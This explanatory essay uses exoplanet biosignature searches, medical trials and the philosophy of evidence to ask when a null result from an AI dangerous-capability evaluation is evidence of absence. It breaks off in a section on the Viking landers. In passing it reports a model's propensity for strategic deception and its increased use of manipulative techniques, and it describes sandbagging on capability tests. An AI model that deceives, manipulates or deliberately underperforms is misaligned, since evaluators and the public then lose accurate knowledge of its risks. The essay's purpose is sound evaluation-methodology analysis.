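# When an AI evaluation finds no dangerous capability: what the search for life teaches about negative results

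## What do "no life detected" and "no dangerous capability detected" report?

One branch of astrobiology, the study of life in the universe, searches for life on planets around other stars. No spacecraft can reach those planets in any useful time, so astronomers look for signs of life in the light that reaches their telescopes. Developers of advanced AI also run a search, called a dangerous-capability evaluation, before they release a model. They test whether the model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as a major cyberattack or the production of a biological weapon, usually by giving it safer tasks that stand in for the real thing. Either search can end in a non-detection, which means that the searchers did not find what they were looking for but leaves open whether it is there.

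Suppose astronomers find no oxygen in a rocky planet's air. They can say that any oxygen is below the amount their instrument could detect. They cannot yet say much about life in general, since Earth had life long before it had much oxygen. Arthur, Nicholson and Mayne (2025) conclude in *Life on the Edge* that the missing oxygen counts only against oxygen-producing life.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives a result of the same form. In preliminary tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved none of 13 simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. Google's testers make between 10 and 200 attempts at a challenge and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. Google concluded that the model was below the company's threshold for dangerous cyber capability and, because it had reached none of the other thresholds either, was acceptable to deploy. Yet the same model had solved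 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set built around single skills, enough to trigger the company's early-warning alert. Taken alone, the result on the 13 cyberattacks supports only a claim about one model, 13 tasks, one set of tools and a limited number of attempts. Concluding that the model cannot give serious help with a cyberattack requires further premises about how well the 13 tasks represent real attacks and how hard the testers tried.

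### Signs of life and the four possible outcomes

A biosignature is a substance, pattern or phenomenon that provides evidence of life, but detecting one does not establish that life is present. *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround* (2026) gives the example of phosphine, a gas that researchers had proposed as a biosignature with no known lifeless source on terrestrial planets. Astronomers then reported it on Venus, but Arthur and colleagues note that unknown chemistry may still be a more plausible explanation than life. A planet can also have life without producing a particular biosignature. A radio signal spelling out the first 100 binary digits of pi would leave little doubt about its origin, but a search for such signals would miss any life that doesn't send them.

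Arthur and colleagues define A as the event that a planet has life and B as the event that observers see the biosignature they are looking for. A result is a true positive if both occur, a false positive if only B occurs, a false negative if only A occurs, and a true negative if neither occurs. Sensitivity is P(B|A), the probability of seeing the biosignature if the planet has life. The same terms fit AI evaluations if A is the event that the model has the capability and B is the event that a test result indicates it.

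Observers never see life or a dangerous capability directly, only signs of it or their absence. A false negative and a true negative leave the same record, such as a featureless stretch of spectrum or a list of failed attempts. Anyone who calls a null result a false negative or a true negative has therefore already assumed, or learned from another source, whether the life or capability is present.

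Suppose astronomers survey 100 planets, 10 of which have life, using a method that has a sensitivity of 0.3 and never gives a false alarm. They detect life on three planets and miss it on seven. They now have three detections and 97 non-detections, and nothing in the data distinguishes the seven missed planets from the 90 without life. More generally, Sandora and Silk (2020) state in *Biosignature Surveys to Exoplanet Yields and Beyond* that the number of inhabited planets in a survey lies between the number of detections and the number of planets surveyed. In this example, the chance that the method misses a planet that has life is 7 in 10. That is easy to confuse with the chance that a planet picked at random from the survey is a false negative, which is 7 in 100 and depends on how common life is as well as on the method.

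*Quantifying the information impact of future searches for exoplanetary biosignatures* (2020) uses "false negative" more narrowly, for biosignatures that are present but go undetected. Under that definition, a planet whose microbes leave no mark on its atmosphere is not a false negative, because there was no biosignature to miss. The wider sense, in which life is present but goes undetected, matters when the question is whether a planet has life. AI evaluation also needs the wider sense, because a test can score every answer correctly and still miss a capability that none of its tasks called for.

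CeSIA's *Limitations*, a section of an online AI safety textbook, says that evaluations cannot conclusively prove that a capability is absent. A success shows that a model has the capability, but a failure may reflect either a real limit or a test that did not bring the capability out. This is correct, but a negative result can still be evidence of absence. Its strength depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of detecting nothing if the life or capability is present, divided by the probability of detecting nothing if it is absent.

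One way to learn about a test's sensitivity is to run it on a positive control, a case known to contain what the test looks for. Earth is the only whole-planet positive control astrobiologists have. Arthur and colleagues cite an estimate that Earth's atmosphere would have shown spectral features consistent with life for about the last 2 billion years, just over half the time that life has existed here. By that estimate, an observer studying the atmosphere before then would have missed the life below. In AI evaluation, even checking that the tasks are solvable can change how a failure should be interpreted. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) mentions a test of research ability that the company replaced after a review found that some problems had no solution under the test conditions, which meant that failing them was no evidence about the model.

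### From a threat to a release decision

The first step in a dangerous-capability evaluation is for developers and outside specialists to work out how somebody could use a model to do severe harm and what obstacles that person faces today. For cyberattacks, Google staff studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, split each into phases from reconnaissance to the attacker's final actions, and asked experts what each phase cost and how much of it AI might automate. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the think tank CSIS, explains that this step comes first because an impressive skill is dangerous only if it materially weakens an obstacle on a credible path to harm.

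Developers derive a threshold from the threat. A model reaches Google's cyber threshold when it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. OpenAI's highest cyber level, Critical, includes a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working exploits for them without human help. Because hacking skill comes in degrees, "absent" has to mean "below the threshold". Astrobiology has no close counterpart to this threshold, since a planet either has life or does not.

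Evaluators can't let a model attack a real hospital network to see whether it succeeds, so they use proxy tasks. Google's older set has 50 challenges that test bottleneck skills one at a time, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. Its 13 newer challenges chain several stages into a complete attack. In biology, a proxy may be a multiple-choice exam, which Google treats as a test of knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for an attack. The choice of proxy limits what evaluators can conclude when a model fails. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, acknowledges that a model may fail a test built around one obstacle and still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested.

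Evaluators then turn to elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, computing budget or extra training to get the best performance a model can give. Google's testers gave Gemini 3 Pro a command line, Python, web search and a program that prompted it to plan and revise its plans. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping a version of the model with its refusals reduced, since even attackers with few resources can often get past refusals. How much effort is enough depends on who the attackers are, and they may try much harder than the developer's own staff. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, call it naive to reason that if the staff could not cause harm with a model, outsiders could not either.

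The evaluators then score the attempts and compare the result with a level that they have matched to the threshold. The scoring rules can greatly affect that result. OpenAI ran one exploit-writing test on GPT-5.6 that gives no credit until the model achieves unauthorised code execution, and another that awards credit across 16 intermediate achievements. A model that gets halfway would score zero on the first and look like a serious concern on the second. Scoring can also require human judgement. Gemini 3 Pro solved two of its 11 hard challenges through unintended shortcuts, but Google's experts counted them after reading the transcripts and deciding that the model could probably have solved them as intended.

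A non-detection becomes a claim of absence at the last step, the release decision. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches no threshold poses acceptable risk because it "should not possess the capabilities" that a severe harm would require. Shah and colleagues call this kind of safety case "inability", meaning that the system is safe because it cannot cause the harm, even if nothing stops it from trying.

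Developers can also give a middle verdict. When Google cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it records that and applies safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI's cyber evaluations in 2026 produced all three verdicts within two months. In July, the company ruled out the Critical level for GPT-5.6, whose strongest version had run hacking research for days at a time and found promising flaws in hardened software, but had not produced a complete working exploit. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that level for its upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached it. The July finding may well be correct for GPT-5.6, which is a different model, but it did not carry over to Astra.

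### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what a system can do under favourable conditions, while a tendency, or propensity, is what it is inclined to do in ordinary ones. CSIS points out that a model can have a dangerous capability without a harmful tendency, and the reverse. An obedient model may help a malicious user do great damage, and a disobedient one may be too weak to do any. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, treats dangerous capability as a potential for harm, since actual harm also depends on the user's intent, the setting and any filter on the model's output.

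Google tested Gemini 3 Pro for both the tendency and the capability to manipulate people. It measured tendency by counting how often the model used manipulative techniques in conversation. It measured capability in a study of 610 people, which compared how far a chatbot and a set of flashcards shifted participants' beliefs and behaviour. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the study found no statistically significant difference in how well the two models manipulated people.

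The distinction matters most where a safety claim rests on inability. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google judged severe harm from this very unlikely, because the model had solved only 3 of 11 challenges in situational awareness (working out and using details of its own setting) and 1 of 4 in stealth. That reassurance rested entirely on a negative capability result. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) challenges this kind of inference. In one counter-case to Google DeepMind's argument, the reviewers object that evaluations observe behaviour on specific tasks, while the safety claim is about capabilities that the model lacks internally.

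A model's tendencies can also make the result of a capability test misleading. A model that refuses a task or deliberately underperforms (which evaluators call sandbagging) scores zero, just like a model that cannot do the task.

### The detection chain

Something that is present gets reported only if a series of steps all succeed. *Habitable worlds with no signs of life* (Cockell, 2013) lists several of these steps for planets. Organisms must evolve a detectable pigment or a metabolism that gives off an unmistakable gas. They must then reach enough biomass to be visible from afar, and astronomers must know the planet well enough to distinguish the gas from what lifeless processes would produce. If the early steps fail, the planet can have a cryptic biosphere, meaning life that is widespread and active but hard or impossible to detect from a distance. An AI evaluation depends on a similar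 series of steps. The pairing in the table is an analogy, not a finding of either field.

| Step | Life on a distant planet | Dangerous capability in an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| A sign arises | Organisms make enough of a gas or pigment to alter the planet's spectrum | Prompts, tools and computing budget bring the model to use the capability |
| The sign survives | Chemical reactions do not remove the gas | No refusal, software fault or time limit cuts the attempt short |
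| The sign reaches the test | Clouds and haze let the relevant light through | The chosen tasks call for this capability |
| The test records it | The instrument separates the signal from noise | The scoring rule gives credit for what the model did |
| Somebody recognises it | Astronomers can exclude a lifeless source | Experts see that the result meets the threshold |

The sensitivity of the whole test is the product of the steps' probabilities:

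P(detected | present) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Each factor is the probability that a step succeeds, given that the life or dangerous capability is present and every earlier step has succeeded. The condition about earlier steps matters because the steps are not independent. For instance, if a planet has enough life to produce a great deal of gas, the gas is more likely to outlast the reactions that destroy it.

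If a test depends on five steps that each succeed with probability 0.8, its overall sensitivity is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so it misses what it is looking for about two times out of three. To reach an overall sensitivity of 0.9, each step would need to succeed about 98% of the time. The overall sensitivity also can't exceed the success probability of the weakest step. If the tasks have only a one in ten chance of calling for the capability, the sensitivity is at most 0.1, however much computing is used on those tasks.

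These factors are hard to estimate. Arthur and colleagues observe that P(B|A) is poorly constrained because we know so little about what alien life must do. A positive control tests only the links it passes through. If a human expert solves a hacking challenge in the same test environment, that shows the challenge is solvable and the scoring works, but not whether the prompts and tools would have drawn out the same skill from a model that had it.

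## When is finding nothing evidence of absence?

Statisticians' warning that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is right when nobody has looked or the search broke down, but taken literally it is false when a completed search finds nothing. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, imagines an expedition to dig for fossils of an animal intermediate in form between two species. If the expedition has not come back yet, or its truck broke down on the way to the site, nobody has learned anything about whether the animal existed. An AI evaluation that crashes before the model's first attempt is equally uninformative. If the expedition completes its digging plan and finds no intermediate fossil, however, that is some evidence that the animal did not exist.

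### The likelihood ratio of a negative result

Let s be the test's sensitivity and f its false positive rate, the probability that it reports a detection when the thing is absent. The test must then report nothing with probability 1 − s if the thing is present and 1 − f if it is absent, so the likelihood ratio of a negative result is

P(nothing detected | present) / P(nothing detected | absent) = (1 − s) / (1 − f)

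This ratio is below 1 whenever s is greater than f, so a negative result counts at least slightly against life if the test is more likely to report life on a living planet than on a dead one. The philosopher Elliott Sober used this argument against the slogan. It rests on the fact that if one result of an experiment would support a hypothesis, the opposite result must count against it. Strevens calls this the "risk principle" in a reply to Sober. Astronomers who would treat oxygen as evidence of life must therefore treat its absence as at least some evidence against life.

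How informative a negative result is depends on the test's false positive rate as well as its sensitivity. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows this for red teaming, in which testers attack a model to make it produce harmful output. Suppose a method of attack succeeds with probability 0.9 against both unsafe and safe models. If the attack fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.1, or 1, so the testers have learned nothing about whether the model is safe. If the method succeeds against safe models with probability only 0.1, the ratio for a failed attack is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, which is substantial evidence of safety. Readers can't tell these cases apart if testers publish only their success rate against unsafe models.

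The ratio would exceed 1 if models with a dangerous capability deliberately failed a test so often that they passed it less often than models without the capability. A negative result would then be evidence that the capability was present.

The odds someone should give after a negative result are the odds they gave before the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model has some capability, which is odds of 3 to 7, and that their test never gives a false positive. The table shows how likely they should think the capability is after a negative result, and what would happen if they tested 1,000 such models, 300 of which have the capability.

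| Sensitivity | Likelihood ratio | Models with the capability among all negative results | Probability of the capability after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 15 of 715 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 150 of 850 | 18% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 270 of 970 | 28% |
| 0 | 1 | 300 of 1,000 | 30% |

If the evaluation had a sensitivity of about 0.33, like the five-step detection chain, a negative result would lower the evaluators' probability that the model has the capability from 30% to about 22%. Many real searches may be even less sensitive. According to Strevens, Sober thinks that people who repeat the slogan have such searches in mind and really mean that absence of evidence is often only very weak evidence of absence.

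### "Negative" trials in medicine

Medical researchers have often treated weak tests as strong ones. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, criticize clinical trials that doctors call "negative" because they found no statistically significant difference between two treatments. By convention, a difference is significant if equally good treatments would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.

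One of their examples is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, the drug octreotide and a procedure called sclerotherapy. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled only 100. With so few, the trial had a 5% chance of giving a significant result if the treatments differed by the amount the researchers considered worthwhile. With a 5% significance threshold, it had about the same chance if the treatments did not differ at all. A non-significant result was therefore about equally likely in either case, which makes its likelihood ratio about 0.95/0.95, or 1. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the two treatments were equally effective.

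The trial's data showed more than the label "not significant" conveys. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of differences compatible with the data, included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. The trial therefore gave some evidence against larger differences, but little against smaller ones that doctors might still care about. This is why Altman and Bland want researchers to report the size of an effect and the uncertainty around it.

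The octreotide trial was an extreme case of a common problem. Altman and Bland cite a survey of 71 trials from 1978–79 that had found no significant difference. Only 30% of them had enough patients to give a 90% chance of detecting a 50% difference in effectiveness. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs (mostly streptokinase) after heart attacks, only five showed a significant benefit, but the combined results showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Altman and Bland blame the many non-significant results for a long delay before doctors recognised the value of streptokinase.

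### Three meanings of "no conclusion"

People who say that a negative result supports no conclusion may mean that the likelihood ratio is 1, that nobody can justify any particular ratio below 1, or that the result changes the probability too little to affect a decision.

The claim that the ratio is 1 is a claim about the test, and it needs support. In the octreotide trial, the support was a calculation from the number of patients. In an AI evaluation, it might be a finding that none of the tasks required the capability in question. The evaluators would then need a different test, because even a thousand negative results with a ratio of 1 would add no evidence.

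Kaur argues that the ratio is about 1 when the question is whether a model could produce a harmful output under any elicitation procedure at all. Kaur says this holds however many prompts the testers try, since a model that produces the output only rarely would probably have passed too. That is too strong if the model has a fixed chance of producing the output on each independent attempt, because enough attempts would eventually reveal it. But the claim is right for a model that can produce the output only under a procedure the testers never use.

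More often, nobody knows the ratio. Strevens thinks the fossil hunters are in this position. If the intermediate animal never existed, they were practically certain to find no fossil of it. If it did exist, their chance of finding nothing depends on how and where the animals lived, whether any remains fossilised, and whether those fossils ended up where the expedition dug. Experts can reasonably disagree about all of this, but they can agree that the chance was less than 1, so finding nothing is some evidence against the animal's existence. But if one expert thinks the ratio is 0.99 and another thinks it is 0.1, they can't agree on whether the animal probably never existed or the expedition hadn't looked hard enough. Strevens concludes that the negative result is evidence only in a subjective sense, which science may have good reason to ignore.

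Evaluators need to know their test's sensitivity only when they find nothing. If the expedition found a fossil, it would show that the animal existed, even if nobody knew how likely the find was. Likewise, if a model completes a cyberattack without help, evaluators know it can do so, even if they don't know how often their test misses that ability.

Strevens admits that this view has an extreme consequence, which is that no amount of fruitless searching counts as scientific evidence against something unless searchers have explored every place it could be. He offers the view as an interpretation of the slogan and says that it may go too far. It does, because people who disagree about a test's exact sensitivity may still agree on a minimum. If everyone accepts that a test with no false positives has a sensitivity of at least 0.5, a negative result must lower a probability of 30% to 18% or less.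 Whether the true sensitivity is 0.6 or 0.9 affects only how much further the probability should fall.

So an unknown sensitivity does not make the ratio 1. Someone who argues that a result is worthless because nobody has measured the test's sensitivity is assuming that the test is no more likely to detect the thing when it is present than when it is absent. That might be true, but we can't conclude it just because the sensitivity is unknown. The right response is to study the test, and to replace it if the ratio turns out to be 1.

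Finally, a result can have a known ratio below 1 and still make no practical difference. Suppose a developer will release a model only if the probability that it has a dangerous capability is below 10%. If that probability starts at 30% and the test has no false positives, the test needs a sensitivity of at least 0.74. A limit of 5% would require 0.88, and a limit of 1% would require 0.98. Finding nothing with a test whose sensitivity is 0.5 is evidence of absence, but it lowers the probability only to 18%, which is too high for release under any of these limits.

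Kaur gives a similar example with 520 prompts, the size of a widely used safety benchmark. Suppose a model produces harmful output either once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. If it produces none in 520, the likelihood ratio is 0.77, which lowers a 30% probability of the higher rate only to about 25%. Small shifts like this can add up over repeated tests. How low the probability must go depends on how much harm a mistake would do, so the same negative result can justify releasing a model to a few trusted testers but not to everyone.

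### Averaging over an unknown sensitivity

Bayesians, who express uncertainty as probabilities and update them as evidence comes in, have a reply to Strevens. If you don't know how sensitive a test is, you can assign a probability to each possible sensitivity and take the average. When the test has no false positives, the likelihood ratio of a single negative result is 1 minus the average sensitivity. Someone who thinks every sensitivity from 0 to 1 is equally likely should use a likelihood ratio of 0.5, which lowers a 30% probability that the thing being tested for is present to 18%.

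Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, model an instrument that may or may not work. With probability r it is fully reliable and always gives the right answer. Otherwise it is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with probability a whatever the truth is. They mostly analyse positive reports, but in the same model the likelihood ratio of a negative report is

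(1 − r)(1 − a) / [r + (1 − r)(1 − a)]

This ratio is below 1 whenever r is above 0, so a negative report is evidence of absence as long as there is some chance the instrument works. For a capability evaluation, the natural worry is a broken test that never detects anything, in which case a is 0 and the ratio is 1 − r. If the evaluators think the test is as likely to be broken as to work, the ratio is 0.5 and their 30% becomes 18%. They should also trust the test a little less. A broken test always finds nothing, while a working one finds nothing only if the capability is absent, so the probability that the test works falls from 50% to 41%.

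The averaging is mathematically sound, but the answer depends heavily on r. Suppose two evaluators both start at 30%, but one is 90% confident that the test works and the other is 10% confident. After the same negative result, the first should think there is a 4% chance that the model has the capability, and the second a 28% chance. If the limit for release is 10%, they will disagree about whether to release the model, and the result can't settle it. Each can use averaging to work out what to believe given their own assumptions, but it doesn't give either of them a reason that the other has to accept, which is what Strevens said was missing.

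In their basic model, Bovens and Hartmann also assume that whether the instrument works is independent of whether the hypothesis is true. That assumption can fail in AI evaluation, so the ratio should use the probability that the test works on an AI model with the capability. If a test works on nine in ten AI models overall but on only half of those with the capability, the evaluators should use 0.5 rather than 0.9.

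### Sober and Mayo on an untested instrument

The philosopher Deborah Mayo asks how well a hypothesis has been tested rather than how probable it is. In Mayo (2025), *Severe Testing*, data are good evidence for a hypothesis only if they agree with it and the hypothesis has passed a test that it would very probably not have passed so well if it were false. Mayo calls the degree to which a test meets the second condition its severity.

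Suppose a test of the hypothesis that a model lacks some capability has only two possible results, "detected" and "not detected". The hypothesis passes if the test detects nothing. If the model does have the capability, the probability that the hypothesis fails is the test's sensitivity. A negative result from a test with a sensitivity of 0.95 therefore supports the hypothesis with a severity of 0.95.

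When the sensitivity is known, Mayo and Sober use the same number but describe the result differently. Mayo (2014), in *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science*, discusses the pressure tests on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, whose crew misread them as showing that any gas leak was within safe limits. Suppose readings as reassuring as theirs would occur 80% of the time even if the pressure was dangerously high. The claim that the well was safe would then have passed with a severity of only 0.2. If a safe well always gave such readings, the likelihood ratio would be 0.8, and someone who had put the chance of danger at 30% should lower it to 26%. On Sober's account, the readings are weak evidence that the well was safe, whereas on Mayo's the test is too poor to justify claiming good evidence of safety.

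Sober and Mayo disagree about what a negative result shows when nobody has tested the instrument. Sober's argument needs only the premise that the instrument is more likely to detect the thing when it is present than when it is absent. Anyone who accepts that premise must accept that a negative result is some evidence of absence, even if they have no idea how much. Mayo requires the person citing the result to show that the test had a reasonable chance of exposing the claim of absence as false. Until they do, she would not let them count the result as evidence for that claim, though this does not mean she thinks the likelihood ratio is 1.

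Mayo retells a joke about a man who defends a reading from a broken radiometer by saying that he usually uses a working one, so he is pretty reliable on average. The joke is meant to mock statisticians who care only about how often a method goes wrong in the long run. Mayo answers that a good long-run record is necessary but not sufficient, because the instrument must also have been able to reveal the error in this case. Evaluators with an untested evaluation are slightly better off than the man in the joke, since he knows that his radiometer is broken and they don't know whether their test is. They can reasonably take some comfort from the record of similar tests, but that record would look the same if their own test were broken.

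The better account depends on how the result will be used. An evaluator deciding which capability to investigate next can sensibly use weak evidence, even without knowing how weak it is, and Sober's account explains why. But a developer who tells the public that a model is safe because it lacks a capability is asking other people to bear the risk. Mayo's standard is more appropriate for that claim, because those people have no reason to share the developer's confidence in an untested evaluation.

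Mayo's second objection to relying on likelihood ratios applies even when the instrument is excellent. A ratio compares two hypotheses, and both may be badly wrong. Suppose somebody sees one white swan and compares the hypothesis that 90% of swans are white with the hypothesis that all swans are black. The white swan refutes the second hypothesis, so the ratio in favour of the first is infinite. But one white swan is hardly any reason to think the proportion is 90% rather than 30% or 60%.

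A search for life can go wrong in the same way. Suppose astronomers think there is a 15% chance that a planet has life that produces detectable oxygen, a 15% chance that it has life that doesn't, and a 70% chance that it has no life. Suppose also that they can detect oxygen perfectly and that only life could produce it there. If they find none, they have ruled out the oxygen-producing life, and the result would be decisive if the only alternative were no life. But the probability that the planet has life of some kind falls only from 30% to 18%. All of that 18% is life that makes no detectable oxygen, up from 15% before they looked.

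## How can a living planet show no sign of life?

In the last example, the astronomers gave a 15% chance to life that makes no detectable oxygen. That was reasonable, because microbes lived on Earth for billions of years under air that probably held too little oxygen for a distant telescope to detect. Detection can fail at any step between the organism and the astronomer. A larger telescope helps when a sign is faint, but not when the organisms make no sign or make one that nobody would recognise.

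### Life that leaves no mark on its planet

Arthur and colleagues use the term "passenger life" for organisms that hardly affect their planet's environment, or affect only a small part of it. If anything is alive on Mars today, it is presumably passenger life. Schwieterman (2018) points out in *Surface and Temporal Biosignatures* that Earth is the only body in the solar system with evidence of life detectable from a distance. Spacecraft can land on Mars and dig, but astronomers studying a planet around another star have only its light, which passenger life does not noticeably change. A spectrum without biosignatures is therefore about as likely from a planet with passenger life as from a lifeless one, which makes the likelihood ratio about 1.

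Life can also be abundant but hidden. Much of Earth's microscopic life lives underground, inside rocks or below the surface of the sea. Cockell measured how little rock is needed to hide it, using rock from the Haughton impact crater in the Canadian Arctic. The rock's surface is too dry and windswept for photosynthetic microbes, but the impact left the rock porous, and microbes grow inside it in a band within a few millimetres of the surface.

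Cockell looked for the "red edge", a jump in brightness at a wavelength of about 700 nanometres. It occurs because chlorophyll absorbs red light but not the near-infrared light just beyond it. The strength of the red edge is

(r_b − r_a) / r_a

where r_a is the average reflectance between 600 and 670 nanometres and r_b is the average between 740 and 800. The exposed interior of the rock scored 0.30. The outer surface directly above the same microbes scored 0.06, about the same as rocks with no microbes in them. A few millimetres of stone had hidden the colony from an instrument in the same room, with no clouds or atmosphere in the way.

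In a second experiment, Cockell put the organisms in the open by mixing them into quartz sand. The bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans* is distinctively red in pure colonies, but at 100 million cells per cubic centimetre, a density typical of rich soils, its colour vanished and the spectrum matched that of clean sand. The same happened with a second bacterium, *Cupriavidus metallidurans*. But *Chroococcidiopsis*, a photosynthetic desert microbe, showed a red edge at only 1 million cells per cubic centimetre. Its cells have 30 to 60 times the volume of the others, and chlorophyll evolved to absorb light efficiently. So the visibility of surface life depends heavily on whether it gets its energy from starlight.

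Cockell proposes a hypothesis for astronomers to test, which is that most habitable worlds have no remotely detectable signs of life. To reject it, they would have to show that

f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄ > 0.5

Here f₁ is the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins. Of those planets, f₂ is the fraction on which life evolves to produce a distinctive gas or pigment. Of those, f₃ is the fraction on which the organisms that produce it become abundant, and f₄ is the fraction of these last planets on which the sign builds up to a detectable level. If the four fractions were equal, each would have to exceed 0.84.

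The hypothesis could be true even if searches rarely missed life, because it also covers habitable planets where life never began and finding nothing is the correct result. Among planets that do have life, only the last three fractions matter. If those three were equal, each would have to exceed 0.79 for most of these planets to be detectable. Nobody knows any of these fractions. Earth shows that a planet can meet all four conditions, but not how often planets do.

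### Gases that never build up in the air

Organisms can produce a distinctive gas in huge quantities and still leave the air almost unchanged. *False negatives for remote life detection on ocean-bearing planets* (Reinhard, Olson and colleagues, 2017) describes how this may have happened on Earth with oxygen and methane. Astrobiologists have long treated these two gases together as a strong biosignature. The gases destroy each other over time, so a planet with plenty of both must have something that keeps replacing them.

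Oxygen passes slowly from the sea to the air, so photosynthetic microbes near the surface can produce it much faster than it escapes. Parts of the surface ocean can therefore hold up to about 10,000 times as much oxygen as they would in equilibrium with the air above. The oxygen that does escape reacts with other gases, such as hydrogen from volcanoes. If these reactions remove oxygen as fast as it escapes, the air stays almost free of it even though the water below is full of organisms producing it. Earth's air may have stayed this way for 500 million years or more after photosynthesis began to produce oxygen.

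Methane can be hard to detect for a different reason. Some microbes in deep marine sediments make it, and others consume it before it reaches the air. Most of this consumption uses other chemicals instead of oxygen, such as sulfate dissolved in seawater. In a computer model of the ocean and atmosphere that Reinhard and colleagues draw on, the amount of methane in the air is extremely sensitive to the amount of sulfate in the sea. A planet can therefore have a large methane cycle that runs almost entirely underwater.

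The combined effect was probably worst in the middle of Earth's history. Very early on, the sea held little sulfate and the air held almost no oxygen, so methane could build up. Later, there was enough sulfate for microbes to consume most of the methane. Oxygen had risen too, but it would still have been hard to detect and was too scarce to maintain a thick ozone layer. More ultraviolet light therefore reached the lower atmosphere, where it helped produce hydroxyl radicals, highly reactive fragments of molecules that destroy methane.

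Reinhard and colleagues put their estimates of the gas levels into a model of how light passes through an atmosphere, to see what a telescope might record from each period. They checked one spectral band for each gas, including ozone, which forms from oxygen and can reveal its presence. The table gives their estimates, and the last column summarises what they concluded from the spectra.

| Period | Millions of years ago | Oxygen (% of today's level) | Methane (parts per million) | What a distant observer could probably detect |
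|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archean | 3,800–2,500 | at most 0.001 | 100–1,000 | Methane, but not oxygen or ozone |
| Lomagundi | 2,200–2,000 | 1–200 | 0.7–6 | Possibly oxygen and ozone |
| Mid-Proterozoic | 1,800–800 | 0.05–1 | 1–20 | Neither oxygen nor methane, and ozone only with difficulty |
| Phanerozoic | 543–0 | 25–140 | 0.7–6 | Oxygen and ozone for most of the period, but methane only with difficulty |

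Oxygen and methane were not both easy to detect in any period of Earth's history. An observer who required both gases would have missed life on Earth for most of its history, and might miss it even today without an instrument that can separate very fine detail in the spectrum. Methane alone could have been detected in the Archean, but it would have been hard to interpret because lifeless processes can also make it. Reinhard and colleagues conclude that oxygen and ozone were a poor guide to the presence of life until about 500 million years ago. The time since then is about a seventh of the 3.5 billion years for which, according to Cockell, there is reliable fossil evidence of life.

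Arthur and colleagues cite a much higher figure, saying that Earth's atmosphere has shown features consistent with life for about 2 billion years. Oxygen levels in the mid-Proterozoic could explain much of the difference. Sulfur in ancient rocks shows when oxygen first rose above one or two parts per million, but not how far it rose after that. Other evidence, including chromium in marine sediments and the loss of iron from ancient soils, suggests that oxygen stayed low, perhaps with short-lived increases. If oxygen was near the top of the estimated range, a telescope that could observe ultraviolet light might have detected ozone, which absorbs strongly at those wavelengths even at less than one part per million.

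Reinhard and colleagues also call their assessment qualitative. They did not simulate a particular telescope at a particular distance, so the spectra show which features would be deep or shallow but not how often an observer would find them. If the two estimates are treated as rough limits, an observer who examined Earth's atmosphere at a random time since life appeared would have had between a one in seven and a slightly better than even chance of seeing something consistent with life.

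Oceans make the problem worse, although astronomers normally count them as a reason to study a planet. They give life a place to spread, but a gas produced underwater must pass through the water, and past microbes that consume it, before it reaches the air. Reinhard and colleagues expect life on land to be easier to detect because it exchanges gases with the atmosphere directly. They therefore want astronomers to find out whether a planet has oceans before interpreting its atmosphere. They also suggest looking for seasonal changes in methane, which would be harder to explain without life than a steady level.

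### The Viking landers and the missing organic matter

Even when a sign reaches the instrument, the instrument may be too weak to record it. *Non-detection of O2/O3 informs frequency of Earth-like planets with LUVOIR* (2020) compares two proposed space telescopes, HabEx, with a 4-metre mirror, and LUVOIR, with a 15-metre one. Suppose every Earth-like planet they observed had life and followed Earth's oxygen history. HabEx would still have up to a 22% chance of finding no oxygen or ozone on any of them, while LUVOIR would have essentially no chance of this. HabEx would also avoid this outcome if mid-Proterozoic oxygen had been at 10% of today's level, ten times the top of Reinhard and colleagues' range.

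An instrument can also destroy what it is looking for. NASA's two Viking landers reached Mars in 1976 and searched the soil for organic compounds, the carbon-based molecules from which all known life is built. Scientists expected to find some, because organic compounds also form without life and meteorites carry them to Mars. Each lander heated soil in a small oven, to as much as 500°C, and analysed the gases that came off. *The Viking Biology Experiments on Mars revisited* (McKay, Quinn and Stoker, 2025) reports that the only possible organic compounds detected were two simple compounds of carbon and chlorine. One lander recorded chloromethane at 15 parts per billion, and the other dichloromethane at between 0.04 and 40 parts per billion. The Viking team attributed both to contamination from Earth, where cleaning fluids contain them.

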